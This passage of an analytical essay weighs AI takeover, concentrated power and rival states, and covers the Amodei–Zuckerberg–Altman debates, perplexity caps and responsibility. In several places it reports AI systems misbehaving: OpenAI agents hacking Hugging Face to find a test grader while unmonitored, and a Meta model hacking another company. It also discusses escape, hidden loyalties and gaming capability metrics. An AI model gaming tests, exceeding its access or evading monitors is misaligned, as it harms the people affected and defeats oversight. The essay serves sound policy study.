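A ranking by expected loss also isn't enough to decide what to work on. If a year of work could lower any one of the three probabilities by one percentage point, then even with the original losses, working on rule by a few would reduce the expected loss by 0.4, while working on loss of control would reduce it by 1. Nobody knows how much the work would actually achieve, but experts in the Delphi survey expected practical precautions to help about equally against power centralization and misaligned AI.

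There are reasons for pessimism about both control by no one and lasting totalitarian control. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes an employee who says the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that war, resistance and failed successions have typically brought down totalitarian states, and that individuals have little influence over any of these. For that reason, preventing such a state looks easier than removing it.

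### A human ruler or a machine

Most people would probably prefer a human dictator to an AI that had seized power, since even a tyrant wants some of the things other people want. Tom Davidson leans toward the opposite view in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an argument he first published in January 2025.

Davidson starts by comparing ordinary people with ordinary AI models. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from both. Developers reward models for being helpful and honest, and they can watch a model in training far more closely than any society watches its citizens. He thinks this training and oversight have already made models kinder than most people.

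The comparison, though, should be between the people and AI systems that would actually seize power, not the average ones. Suppose one person in a hundred is ruthless and would take over half the time if given the chance, while anyone else would do so one time in a hundred. About a third of the people who take over would then be ruthless. Davidson expects the winner to be narcissistic, psychopathic and manipulative, traits that psychologists call the "dark triad". Such a person might also want revenge or enjoy cruelty. An AI with strange goals might neglect people or get rid of them, but it would have no obvious reason to torment them.

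If an AI seized power, that would also be a reason to doubt its values. If developers tried to build an obedient system and it took over anyway, their training failed, and it may have failed at more than obedience. People also know less about what an AI might value than about what humans value, so the worst cases under an AI could be much worse than those under a human ruler. Davidson answers that a takeover mainly shows that the AI did not respect human control, and that its developers could have failed at that and still have given it decent aims. He also concedes that a human ruler who has won and has everything he wants has less reason to hurt anyone.

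His most serious doubt is that developers may train future models mostly on automated tasks with automated scoring, which reward a model for finishing the job and for avoiding anything that doesn't contribute to it. A world run by such a system might contain little that people value. This doubt looks stronger since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in order to pass a test.

Davidson also posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, where Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the argument holds if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. Hubinger expected developers to use much more training that rewards results, which he thought would make alignment harder. Another reader pointed out that this kind of training often produces unintended goals. In one case, a system that was supposed to identify tumors learned to identify rulers instead.

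The same reader argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, but an AI with unpredictable goals might well cause that. As long as people are alive, their situation can improve. Someone else answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. Hitler needed others to cooperate, but if he could have replaced anyone with machines, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity.

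Much of this disagreement depends on how likely an AI takeover is to end in extinction. If we keep 40 as the loss from a human ruler, and an AI takeover either kills everybody (a loss of 100) or leaves people fairly well off (a loss of 10), then the two takeovers are equally bad when the chance of extinction is one in three. If extinction counts double, they are equally bad at about 16%. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the actual chance of extinction far above both figures. Nobody can estimate it well enough to say which takeover would be worse, but Davidson gives good reasons not to assume that a human takeover would be the milder one.

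### Rulers from home or abroad

In the invented example, rule by a few and rule by a rival state each had a loss of 40. Whether they are equally bad depends on who is judging.

A citizen of a democracy would lose free elections and independent courts whether a few people in her own country or a rival state took control. Rulers from her own country would probably speak her language and have friends and relatives among the people they ruled, which might restrain them a little. Foreign rulers would have fewer such ties, and her country would also lose its independence, which many people value even under a bad government. But foreign rulers can go home, as Britain's did when it left India in 1947, partly because it could no longer afford to stay. A dictator who loses power at home may have nowhere to go and so fights harder to keep it. AI would make foreign rulers less likely to withdraw by making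 a distant country cheaper to control.

To a woman in Manila, leaders who took power in a coup in Washington and Communist Party leaders in Beijing would both be foreign rulers. Her government can bargain with the United States and China because each wants its support, and it would lose that advantage if either one dominated the world. She would care more about how the dominant country's leaders treated foreigners than about which of the two groups was in charge.

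After a coup in his own country, a dissident might find shelter in another, but a state that dominated the world could reach him anywhere. If he already lives under an autocrat, he may have little to lose from a foreign conquest and may even hope for one, though he could not hold the conqueror to its promises.

Living in a democracy protects people less than it seems to. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across political regimes and finds that the features that enable authoritarianism, such as centralized data and gaps in oversight, do not correspond neatly to regime type. A democracy can therefore unintentionally build much of what a police state needs, and a later ruler would inherit it.

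### Whether such a regime could end

The best-known work on this question is economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In an excerpt on the economics site Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

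80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarizes Caplan's argument that these regimes ended through military defeat or succession. New leaders relaxed control, partly because they could see that people in freer countries lived better. A totalitarian state falls behind its rivals if it keeps out foreign influence, but letting that influence in may produce leaders who no longer believe in the system. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession. He also fears movement toward a world government, because it would have no freer neighbors.

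Caplan recounts on Econlib (2008) that he gave a 5% chance, or about 0.5% per century if spread evenly, that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, considers the risk much lower because most long-lasting regimes would not be truly perpetual. But Caplan's estimate requires the regime to last only a thousand years, so they are not assessing quite the same risk. Caplan was also writing long before today's AI.

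AI could solve the problem of succession for dictatorships. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines a regime that saves a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. According to a contributor to Econlib's *The theory and practice of oligarchical collectivism book club commentary part 6*, dictators have until now had milder successors because they removed everyone almost as ruthless as themselves, though North Korea's ruling family may be an exception. If the AI workforce remained loyal to the founder's instructions, a milder successor could not change much. People would still live under a dead man's orders, so in a sense nobody would be in control.

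AI surveillance and robot soldiers would also make revolt harder. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought the threat of revolution forced dictators to choose the policies a democracy would have chosen. Caplan (2008), in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, disputes this even for dictators without AI, but AI would weaken whatever restraint the threat does provide. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, says technology also helps rebels, for example through encrypted messages, so he does not regard the outcome as certain.

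*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a government cannot frighten or punish an autonomous AI that breaks its laws, and because automation will leave it with more unemployed, angry citizens. The first reason is plausible, but an AI that escaped a dictator's control might escape everyone else's too. The second assumes that citizens could still put pressure on a state that no longer needed their work.

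Reform from within depends heavily on how many independent powers remain. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will keep protecting the countries that have them, a dictatorship in one country would still have to keep up with the others, and its leaders could still see how people live elsewhere. A coup at home would then be easier to reverse than world domination by any state, even a democratic one. Having several independent powers would not help much if every major power became a dictatorship, which is close to Amodei's fear of rival blocs that each repress their own people.

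A regime can last a long time without being invincible. One with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 13% chance of surviving for a century. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the chance of surviving a century would be about 90%, and a thousand years about 37%. Ord counts even a regime that eventually ends as an existential catastrophe if it leaves humanity without a good chance of a worthwhile future. If humanity would still have that chance after the regime ended, he calls it a dark age.

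### Whether to hand over decisions on purpose

People might choose to let AI govern if it could do so better than they do. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give superintelligent AI some power to make decisions. Supporters of this view say that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer, it makes sense for people to drive far less, and they would apply the same reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters.

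Mills also cited Amodei, who told the *New York Times* in February that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if that makes the decisions worse. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

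Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy and said faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), he called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would also accept limits on how independently AI builds new AI, and thinks companies may need to slow some uses of AI to give people time to adapt to job losses.

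Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit his distinction between tasks and government fairly well. In a 2024 essay, he raised the possibility of an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. That remark is the hardest to fit, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

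Kulveit and colleagues warn that delegating tasks to AI can also gradually turn into letting it govern. It therefore matters a great deal whether people can take back decisions they have delegated.

Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, sided with him. On November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

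Many people in the industry seem to expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus" and told a Harvard audience that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who sees no alternative to rule by AI once superintelligence exists. He doesn't want it, but he thinks it would be much better than everybody dying.

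Critics disagree about whether to believe Amodei's disavowal of AI handoverism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers the Axios framing uncharitable and Amodei's reply consistent with Amodei's record. But Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from not building superintelligence, every plan he knows of that avoids a handover is at least as bad. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and finds this support more explicit in statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted to build machines that replace people in the first place.

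Part of the dispute is about what self-government is worth. Someone who values it only for its results would assign a loss near zero to rule by a kind and competent AI. Someone who thinks people have a right to make their own mistakes might assign it a loss of 40, the same as for a human dictatorship. Amodei's reply to Axios puts him closer to the second position. People who take the first position would need to be sure that the AI was kind, because they could not correct a mistake after an irreversible handover.

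## Whether guarding against one danger worsens another

People who want to keep humans in charge still have to decide which humans may use the strongest models. In Windows on Theory, Barak describes this choice as a trade-off between control and distribution. Control means keeping the best models, and the research behind them, with the government or a few trusted companies. Fewer people could then use AI to design a germ or attack a power grid, but the government or those companies would have tools that nobody else had. Distribution means giving nearly everyone access, which makes it harder for anyone to dominate but easier for a malicious person to do damage.

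Suppose each organization with a dangerous model has a 1% chance of misusing it or letting it leak. The chance of at least one failure is about 5% with five organizations and 63% with a hundred. Five looks much safer, but only if none of them uses its advantage against everyone else.

Barak thinks neither extreme would end well, but he leans toward distribution. He would accept restrictions aimed at a specific, measurable danger. He expects AI to help software's defenders more than its attackers in the long run, because it makes flaws cheap to fix and could do the work of security staff that a small hospital can't afford. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees a model's refusal to answer as a way to gain time for better defenses, such as faster vaccines.

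### Six remedies compared

The table applies the same test to six proposals. It separates the two meanings of "control by no one" because a remedy for misaligned AI may do nothing about competition. The entries are judgments, and the details of a proposal could change several of them.

| Remedy | Control by a few | Control by a rival state | Misaligned AI | Competition nobody directs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
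| One national AI project | Worse: no domestic competitor could check it | Unclear: it pools chips, but China may do the same | Unclear: less haste at home, perhaps more against China | Better at home: companies stop racing |
| Export controls | Slightly worse: other countries depend more on American firms | Better for a time: China gets fewer chips | Better only if the leader uses its lead for safety | Unclear: a longer lead, but less trust |
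| Open weights | Better: owners can't cut users off | Worse: the rival gets the model too | Worse: nobody can recall a faulty model | Worse: more developers compete closely |
| A verified pause | Unclear: it stops leaders pulling away but may protect their position | Better if both sides comply | Better: safety research gains time | Better: nobody loses by slowing down |
| Access for courts, legislatures and the press | Better: more people can expose abuse | Little effect | Slightly better: more people look for faults | Slightly better: lawmakers can keep up |
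| Alignment research | Mixed: AI also obeys bad owners more reliably | Little effect: both sides can use it | Better: it addresses the cause | Little effect: obedient AI can still race |

Alignment research could make a coup easier, which its supporters often overlook. A leader planning a coup might hesitate to rely on machines that could turn on him, and better alignment would remove that worry. Barak thinks export controls can only delay China, because it already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and the gap is widening.

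### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks what would happen if a single project replaced the competing Western companies.

The project would end the race between those companies, though teams inside it might still compete. It would also end some useful competition, since companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research partly to seem more responsible than their rivals.

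A project with all the West's chips could ease the race with China or intensify it. The project might build a longer lead, which would give it more time to stop and test. But China might respond by pooling its own chips or blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause at the crucial moment.

A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but also a more valuable target. Forethought thinks the added security would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has both the skill and a very strong motive.

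The analysis is less evenly balanced on power, where it mostly counts against a lone project. Such a project would face no competitor with the expertise to expose a hidden loyalty in its models, and it could keep its best models to itself without losing customers. It would also work closely with one president. Its founders could build in checks and balances, but the project might abandon them once it was powerful enough.

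Forethought tentatively concludes that a single AI project would do more harm than good, and warns against confidence in either direction. Its conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the chance of doom from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept most of the analysis and still want a single project, because each additional project is another chance to build a system that escapes. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of building one, the chance that at least one did would be 41%. Developers copy one another's methods, so extra projects would add less risk than this calculation suggests. Bureaucracy might also slow a single project, which would reassure people who fear misaligned AI but worry those who fear China.

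The design of a project may matter more than the number of projects. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. If there were several projects, a government could limit the leader's advantage by making it sell the others any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a joint project between governments. If China took part, people would have less reason to fear a rival's victory, but there would be even fewer independent developers to expose abuse.

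### Zuckerberg's case for giving everyone the strongest models

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg argues for distributing AI widely. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to businesses, hackers and AI itself, and expects many agents with different aims to check one another. He thinks the most dangerous course is for companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that he published the essay days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company.

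The comparison with lawyers works because a trial gives both sides similar tasks and has a judge. Attackers and defenders don't always have such similar tasks. A person who releases a germ has to succeed only once, while defenders have to develop a vaccine and deliver it to millions of people. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, thinks attackers would have a strong advantage in the worst biological cases. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have. He would control the physical materials and change course if harmful examples began to appear. Waiting for examples is sensible when the harms are small, but the first biological example could be a pandemic.

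Amodei wants governments to regulate frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Outside testers would check each large model for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Zuckerberg fears that America could lose its lead if there is even a month's delay. He would instead give the government early versions of each model so it could repair critical systems before the public release.

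Both proposals would give the executive branch more power. Zuckerberg's would give it the newest AI before anyone else had it, and Amodei's would let it decide what everyone else may use. Amodei would limit the blocking power to those four risks and add protections against political favoritism. His company's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that much would depend on those protections. He also proposes that anyone facing government legal action should have AI at least as capable as the government's, which would come close to making Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyer a legal right.

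Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has power and neglects whether people can control the systems at all. Zuckerberg does discuss control, reasoning that if billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, developers must have solved alignment to individuals' interests. This argument is weak because people can like a product that serves them badly, as Sharma and colleagues found with Claude.

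Zuckerberg's own example of self-improving AI is an even bigger problem for his argument. He imagines an AI that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same hardware. If its owner kept the method secret and had a share *s* of the world's computing power, the owner would have the equivalent of 100*s*, against 1 − *s* for everyone else, and would overtake the rest of the world combined once *s* passed 1/101, or about 1%. Google already owns far more than that. Zuckerberg hopes that several companies will reach this point together and that most computing power will go toward goals people choose, but he also admits that any company that spends too little on self-improvement will fall behind.

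Wide access can mean offering many people a monitored model or releasing its weights, and an argument for one does not always support the other. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can do neither once it has released the weights. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who is thinking of using an American model. If the worst that can happen is a refusal, he may as well try, but if using the model might expose his plans, he has a lot to lose. This is a good argument for offering a monitored model to millions of people, but it doesn't apply to open weights. However, the company can also cut off a journalist whom the president dislikes, and open weights protect against that.

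Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta could not read conversations. Barak suggests letting AI monitors, rather than people, read conversations, with strict rules on what the monitors may report.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Brockman agree that competition helps prevent concentrated power, but they want the competitors to accept common limits. Their essay, published with OpenAI on November 30, proposes that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. They think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded human understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.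 Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter about online learning, dismissed OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism goes too far, but adjustable limits restrain companies only if someone outside those companies decides when to adjust them.

Their suggested yardstick, perplexity, comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next, its loss *L* is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is e^*L*. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so the limit would be a figure that no developer's model could go below.

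In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but listed three drawbacks. One is that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks such as coding and earns rewards for good results. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports his examples. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

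A company could also make its perplexity look worse without weakening its model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. A single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, however capable the model is otherwise. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

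Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting the first stage of training would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A rule meant to keep AI under control could therefore make it harder to control. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

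It is uncertain how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that open-weight models at a fixed perplexity have grown in ability 52% as fast as the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a year's progress would take at most about two years under the limit.

Larsen and colleagues think even an imperfect limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party enforced it. They worry more about companies discovering better training methods and saving them up. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, that company could catch up very quickly.

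Barak fears that a pause could entrench today's leading laboratories, as the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did for states that had already tested nuclear weapons. A common limit would instead stop the leader first and let others catch up, but the leaders would keep their customers, chips and unused discoveries. They would also be the first allowed past the next threshold if passing it required safeguards that only a rich company could afford. The pact would favor the leaders less if an outside body set the tests and helped smaller developers meet them.

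Another weakness of a pact between American companies alone is that it would not bind Chinese developers. China's best open-weight model is about three months behind, so they could reach the pact's limit in roughly that time and keep going.

### Whether the United States and China could agree

American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In October 2026, however, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. Some American companies are more willing to accept international limits. According to The Decoder, OpenAI favors an international body that could slow AI development, and Anthropic had called for the option to pause.

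A pact that both countries obeyed would make it harder for either to gain a decisive advantage and would give safety researchers time. It would also weaken one reason for armies and companies to hand decisions to AI. It would do less to prevent control by a few, and might make it more likely, because two governments would decide who could train powerful AI anywhere. Barak warns that very intrusive inspections could themselves concentrate power. He was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040 Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, combines controls with full research transparency and wide distribution of AI.

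Inspectors would first have to find the chips. A large cluster is hard to hide because 100,000 Nvidia H100s use roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Barak notes that a cheater might disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model, and that research on making models safer can look much like research on making them stronger. Better methods would be the hardest to detect. If they halved the number of chips needed each year, a project that once required 100,000 would need only 12,500 after three years.

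Inspectors would have to catch serious violations before the cheater gained too much, though they would not have to catch every violation. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A country would gain far more from three months of cheating if AI were improving quickly, so an agreement would be much easier to enforce before an intelligence explosion than during one.

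The effects of a pause also depend on its terms. Barak expects that if companies could not release new models but could keep selling old ones, they would compete harder for customers before the pause ended. Governments might also push their research as close to the forbidden threshold as possible.

Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies share chips among its members and make membership more attractive over time, ideally until the whole world joins. The coalition could offer to ease export controls on China in return for inspections. But the controls also give Chinese leaders a reason to think that any pause America proposes is meant to keep China behind.

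### Measures that all three views support

Better security for model weights would help against criminals, a rival's spies and a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. Forethought considers both research on this security and reliable ways to prevent secret loyalties useful, however many AI projects there are. Barak and Zuckerberg both want more help for people who defend important computer systems, and tighter checks on the physical ingredients of biological weapons.

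Courts, legislatures and journalists could use strong AI models without anyone releasing the weights. Amodei would also require autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and other legitimate oversight, perhaps by giving judges an off switch. That would help against both a coup and a malfunction, but the switch would need protection from enemy hackers.

Any of the three fears is also a reason to want companies to monitor their own use of their best models. Barak warns that models have more chances to fail unnoticed in closed settings. Monitoring records could also expose a spy copying a model, an executive secretly training one to obey him, or agents breaking into another company, as OpenAI's did in July.

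## How each view assigns moral responsibility

Monitoring records can show who ignored a warning or gave a secret order, but people still have to judge whether that person deserves blame. The two usual conditions for blame, control and knowledge, go back to Aristotle. A driver with a gun to her head has an excuse because she lacks control. Ignorance excuses people only if it is not their own fault. Aristotle did not excuse a drunk's ignorance, because the drunk could have stayed sober.

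The heads of AI companies can hardly claim they didn't know about the danger. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They instead defend their work on the grounds that they control what their own companies build but not whether somebody else will build it.

Control over an act is different from control over a result. An arsonist who burns down a house did wrong even if lightning would have burned it down an hour later. But the lightning does affect how much better off the owner would have been if the arsonist had stayed at home. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, think this difference is what matters. They have the most trouble with the excuse that someone else would have done it, and they have examined it most carefully.

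### "Better us than someone worse"

Blame is easiest to assign if a small group takes power, because its members can be identified. AI might make it even easier. After a conventional coup, a court has to work out what hundreds of soldiers and clerks knew and whether they could have refused. If machines did the soldiers' and clerks' work, the court would have to question almost no one except the leader and the engineers who made the machines obey him.

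Few leaders think of themselves as seizing power. They are more likely to say that somebody was going to have it and that they were the safest choice. OpenAI began with this argument. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." That December they and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that would work for everyone's benefit and not need to make money for investors.

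The founders soon had the same worry about one another. In September 2017, during talks about a for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman warned Musk that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control of the technology. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AI dictatorship. Musk left the board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 and took billions of dollars from Microsoft. In 2021 Amodei and other former employees founded Anthropic, which they meant to be more careful than OpenAI.

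Suppose a careful developer's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 30% chance. If only one of them will ever build such a system, it should be the careful one, and "better us than them" is a good argument. If both build and the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. The careful developer has then raised the risk from 30% to 44% by joining in, unless its example makes the rival much safer. Google kept building after OpenAI entered the field. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried to release their own chatbot.

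OpenAI's founders could reply that they wanted to prevent a monopoly and succeeded, since several companies now compete at the frontier. That is true, and someone who fears control by a few can give them credit for it, but someone who fears AI that escapes human control may blame them for adding another competitor.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Anyone who sincerely believes it is better to build AGI themselves than to leave it to someone worse should accept a rule like this, because the argument no longer applies once somebody better is ahead. But the developer decides who counts as better. The political theorist Hannah Arendt saw this weakness in officials who had stayed in their posts under the Nazis to prevent something worse, and wrote that "those who choose the lesser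 evil forget very quickly that they chose evil."

### "If we stop, they will not"

The argument is more persuasive when the competitor is a hostile government. American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September call for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless.

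Arms dealers used the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" long before AI companies did. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* replies that nearly everyone who took part in the atrocities of a death camp could truthfully have said the same. The excuse therefore can't by itself justify selling weapons, but it might still count for something, and the philosopher Jonathan Glover tried to find out how much.

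Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* describes a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he knows that if he refuses, someone else will take the job.

Glover thinks it is not a good reply to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Fully described, the scientist is "working on weapons when an equally skilled person would otherwise do it," and if everyone in that position did so, the result would be no different. The question can also be dangerous. A country that asks what would happen if everyone disarmed might give up its nuclear weapons without considering how other countries would react, and they might destroy it. People who fear a rival state have the same worry about an AI pause.

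Glover prefers to count the decision's other effects. A scientist who refuses a job in weapons research can look for more useful work, while the other applicants probably don't choose their jobs that way. His refusal makes weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without being a hypocrite. These effects are small for an obscure scientist, and Glover accepts that one with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. But they could be enormous for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell.

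This is a problem for the people in AI who use the excuse most prominently. An unknown engineer can plausibly say that nobody would notice if he refused, but the head of a leading laboratory is in Russell's position.

Now suppose that only the first system built matters, and that a developer's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the developer abstains, there is a 90% chance that a rival will build an equally dangerous one. Abstaining therefore lowers the chance of disaster to 90% of 20%, or 18%. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people in the world, that reduction would prevent 160 million expected deaths, though two percentage points may seem a small return for giving up the lead.

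In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) lists ignoring small chances among five mistakes in "moral mathematics." He grants that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer who ignored the same chance of killing a million people would clearly be wrong. Such chances also add up, because a reactor has many parts and each could fail on any day. An AI company that releases one slightly risky model after another is in a similar position.

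The same arithmetic can favor building. The invented ranking of outcomes counted loss of control as a loss of 100 and rule by a rival state as a loss of 40. If the disaster here is loss of control, abstaining lowers the expected loss by 2. But if abstaining also raised the chance of rule by a rival state by ten percentage points, it would add 4 to the expected loss, making building the better choice. Parfit's point therefore doesn't require a developer to stop, but it does rule out "it makes no difference" as a reason to continue.

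The answer also depends heavily on what the rival would do. *America First* speculates that foreign developers may rely so much on what American companies release that the United States could slow everyone down by acting alone. If losing access to American models cut the rival's chance of building to 50%, abstaining would lower the risk of disaster to 10%. But if the rival were just as likely to build as before and its system had a 25% chance of causing disaster, abstaining would raise the risk to 22.5%. Nobody has measured these quantities well. A government that says "they will not stop" is predicting what another country will do, and it can be at fault for not checking that prediction.

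Parfit also considers harms that several people cause together. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, each can say that his own shot made no difference. Parfit answers that they harmed the man together, because he would have lived if both had acted differently. If two governments both built AI that escaped, and either system would have been enough to ruin the world, neither government could excuse itself by saying that the other's system would have ruined the world anyway.

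He adds that people should ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better by acting together, and whether they could have persuaded the others. By this standard, a government may have good reasons not to stop alone, but it needs separate reasons for refusing to negotiate. Trump's decision in October not to work with China on AI safety is therefore harder to justify than a decision to keep developing AI while China does.

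However, Parfit says people ought to join such an effort only if they believe enough others will. A government that could not tell whether its rival had stopped might reasonably lack that belief. It would then have good reason to work on inspections, which could give each side grounds to believe the other had stopped.

### When nobody foresaw what the machine did

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from a 2004 article by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. With an ordinary machine, the maker answers for faults in the design and the operator for misuse, because they can predict how it will behave. A machine that keeps learning changes its behavior after it leaves the factory. Matthias thought it unfair to blame either the maker or the operator for actions they could not predict or prevent. Society could stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody would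 answer for some of the harm they did.

Developers of today's AI models usually have a weaker case for denying responsibility than the manufacturer Matthias describes, because most of the learning happens before release, when they can still test and change the model.

Blame doesn't require knowing exactly what will happen, so OpenAI can be at fault even though nobody there told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and perhaps nobody could have guessed that they would go there to look for a grader. Similarly, the owner of a vicious dog is at fault for letting it loose in a park, even without knowing whom it will bite. OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking without its monitors, so it is hard to argue that there is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no one can fairly be blamed, although it may be hard to say which employees should have acted.

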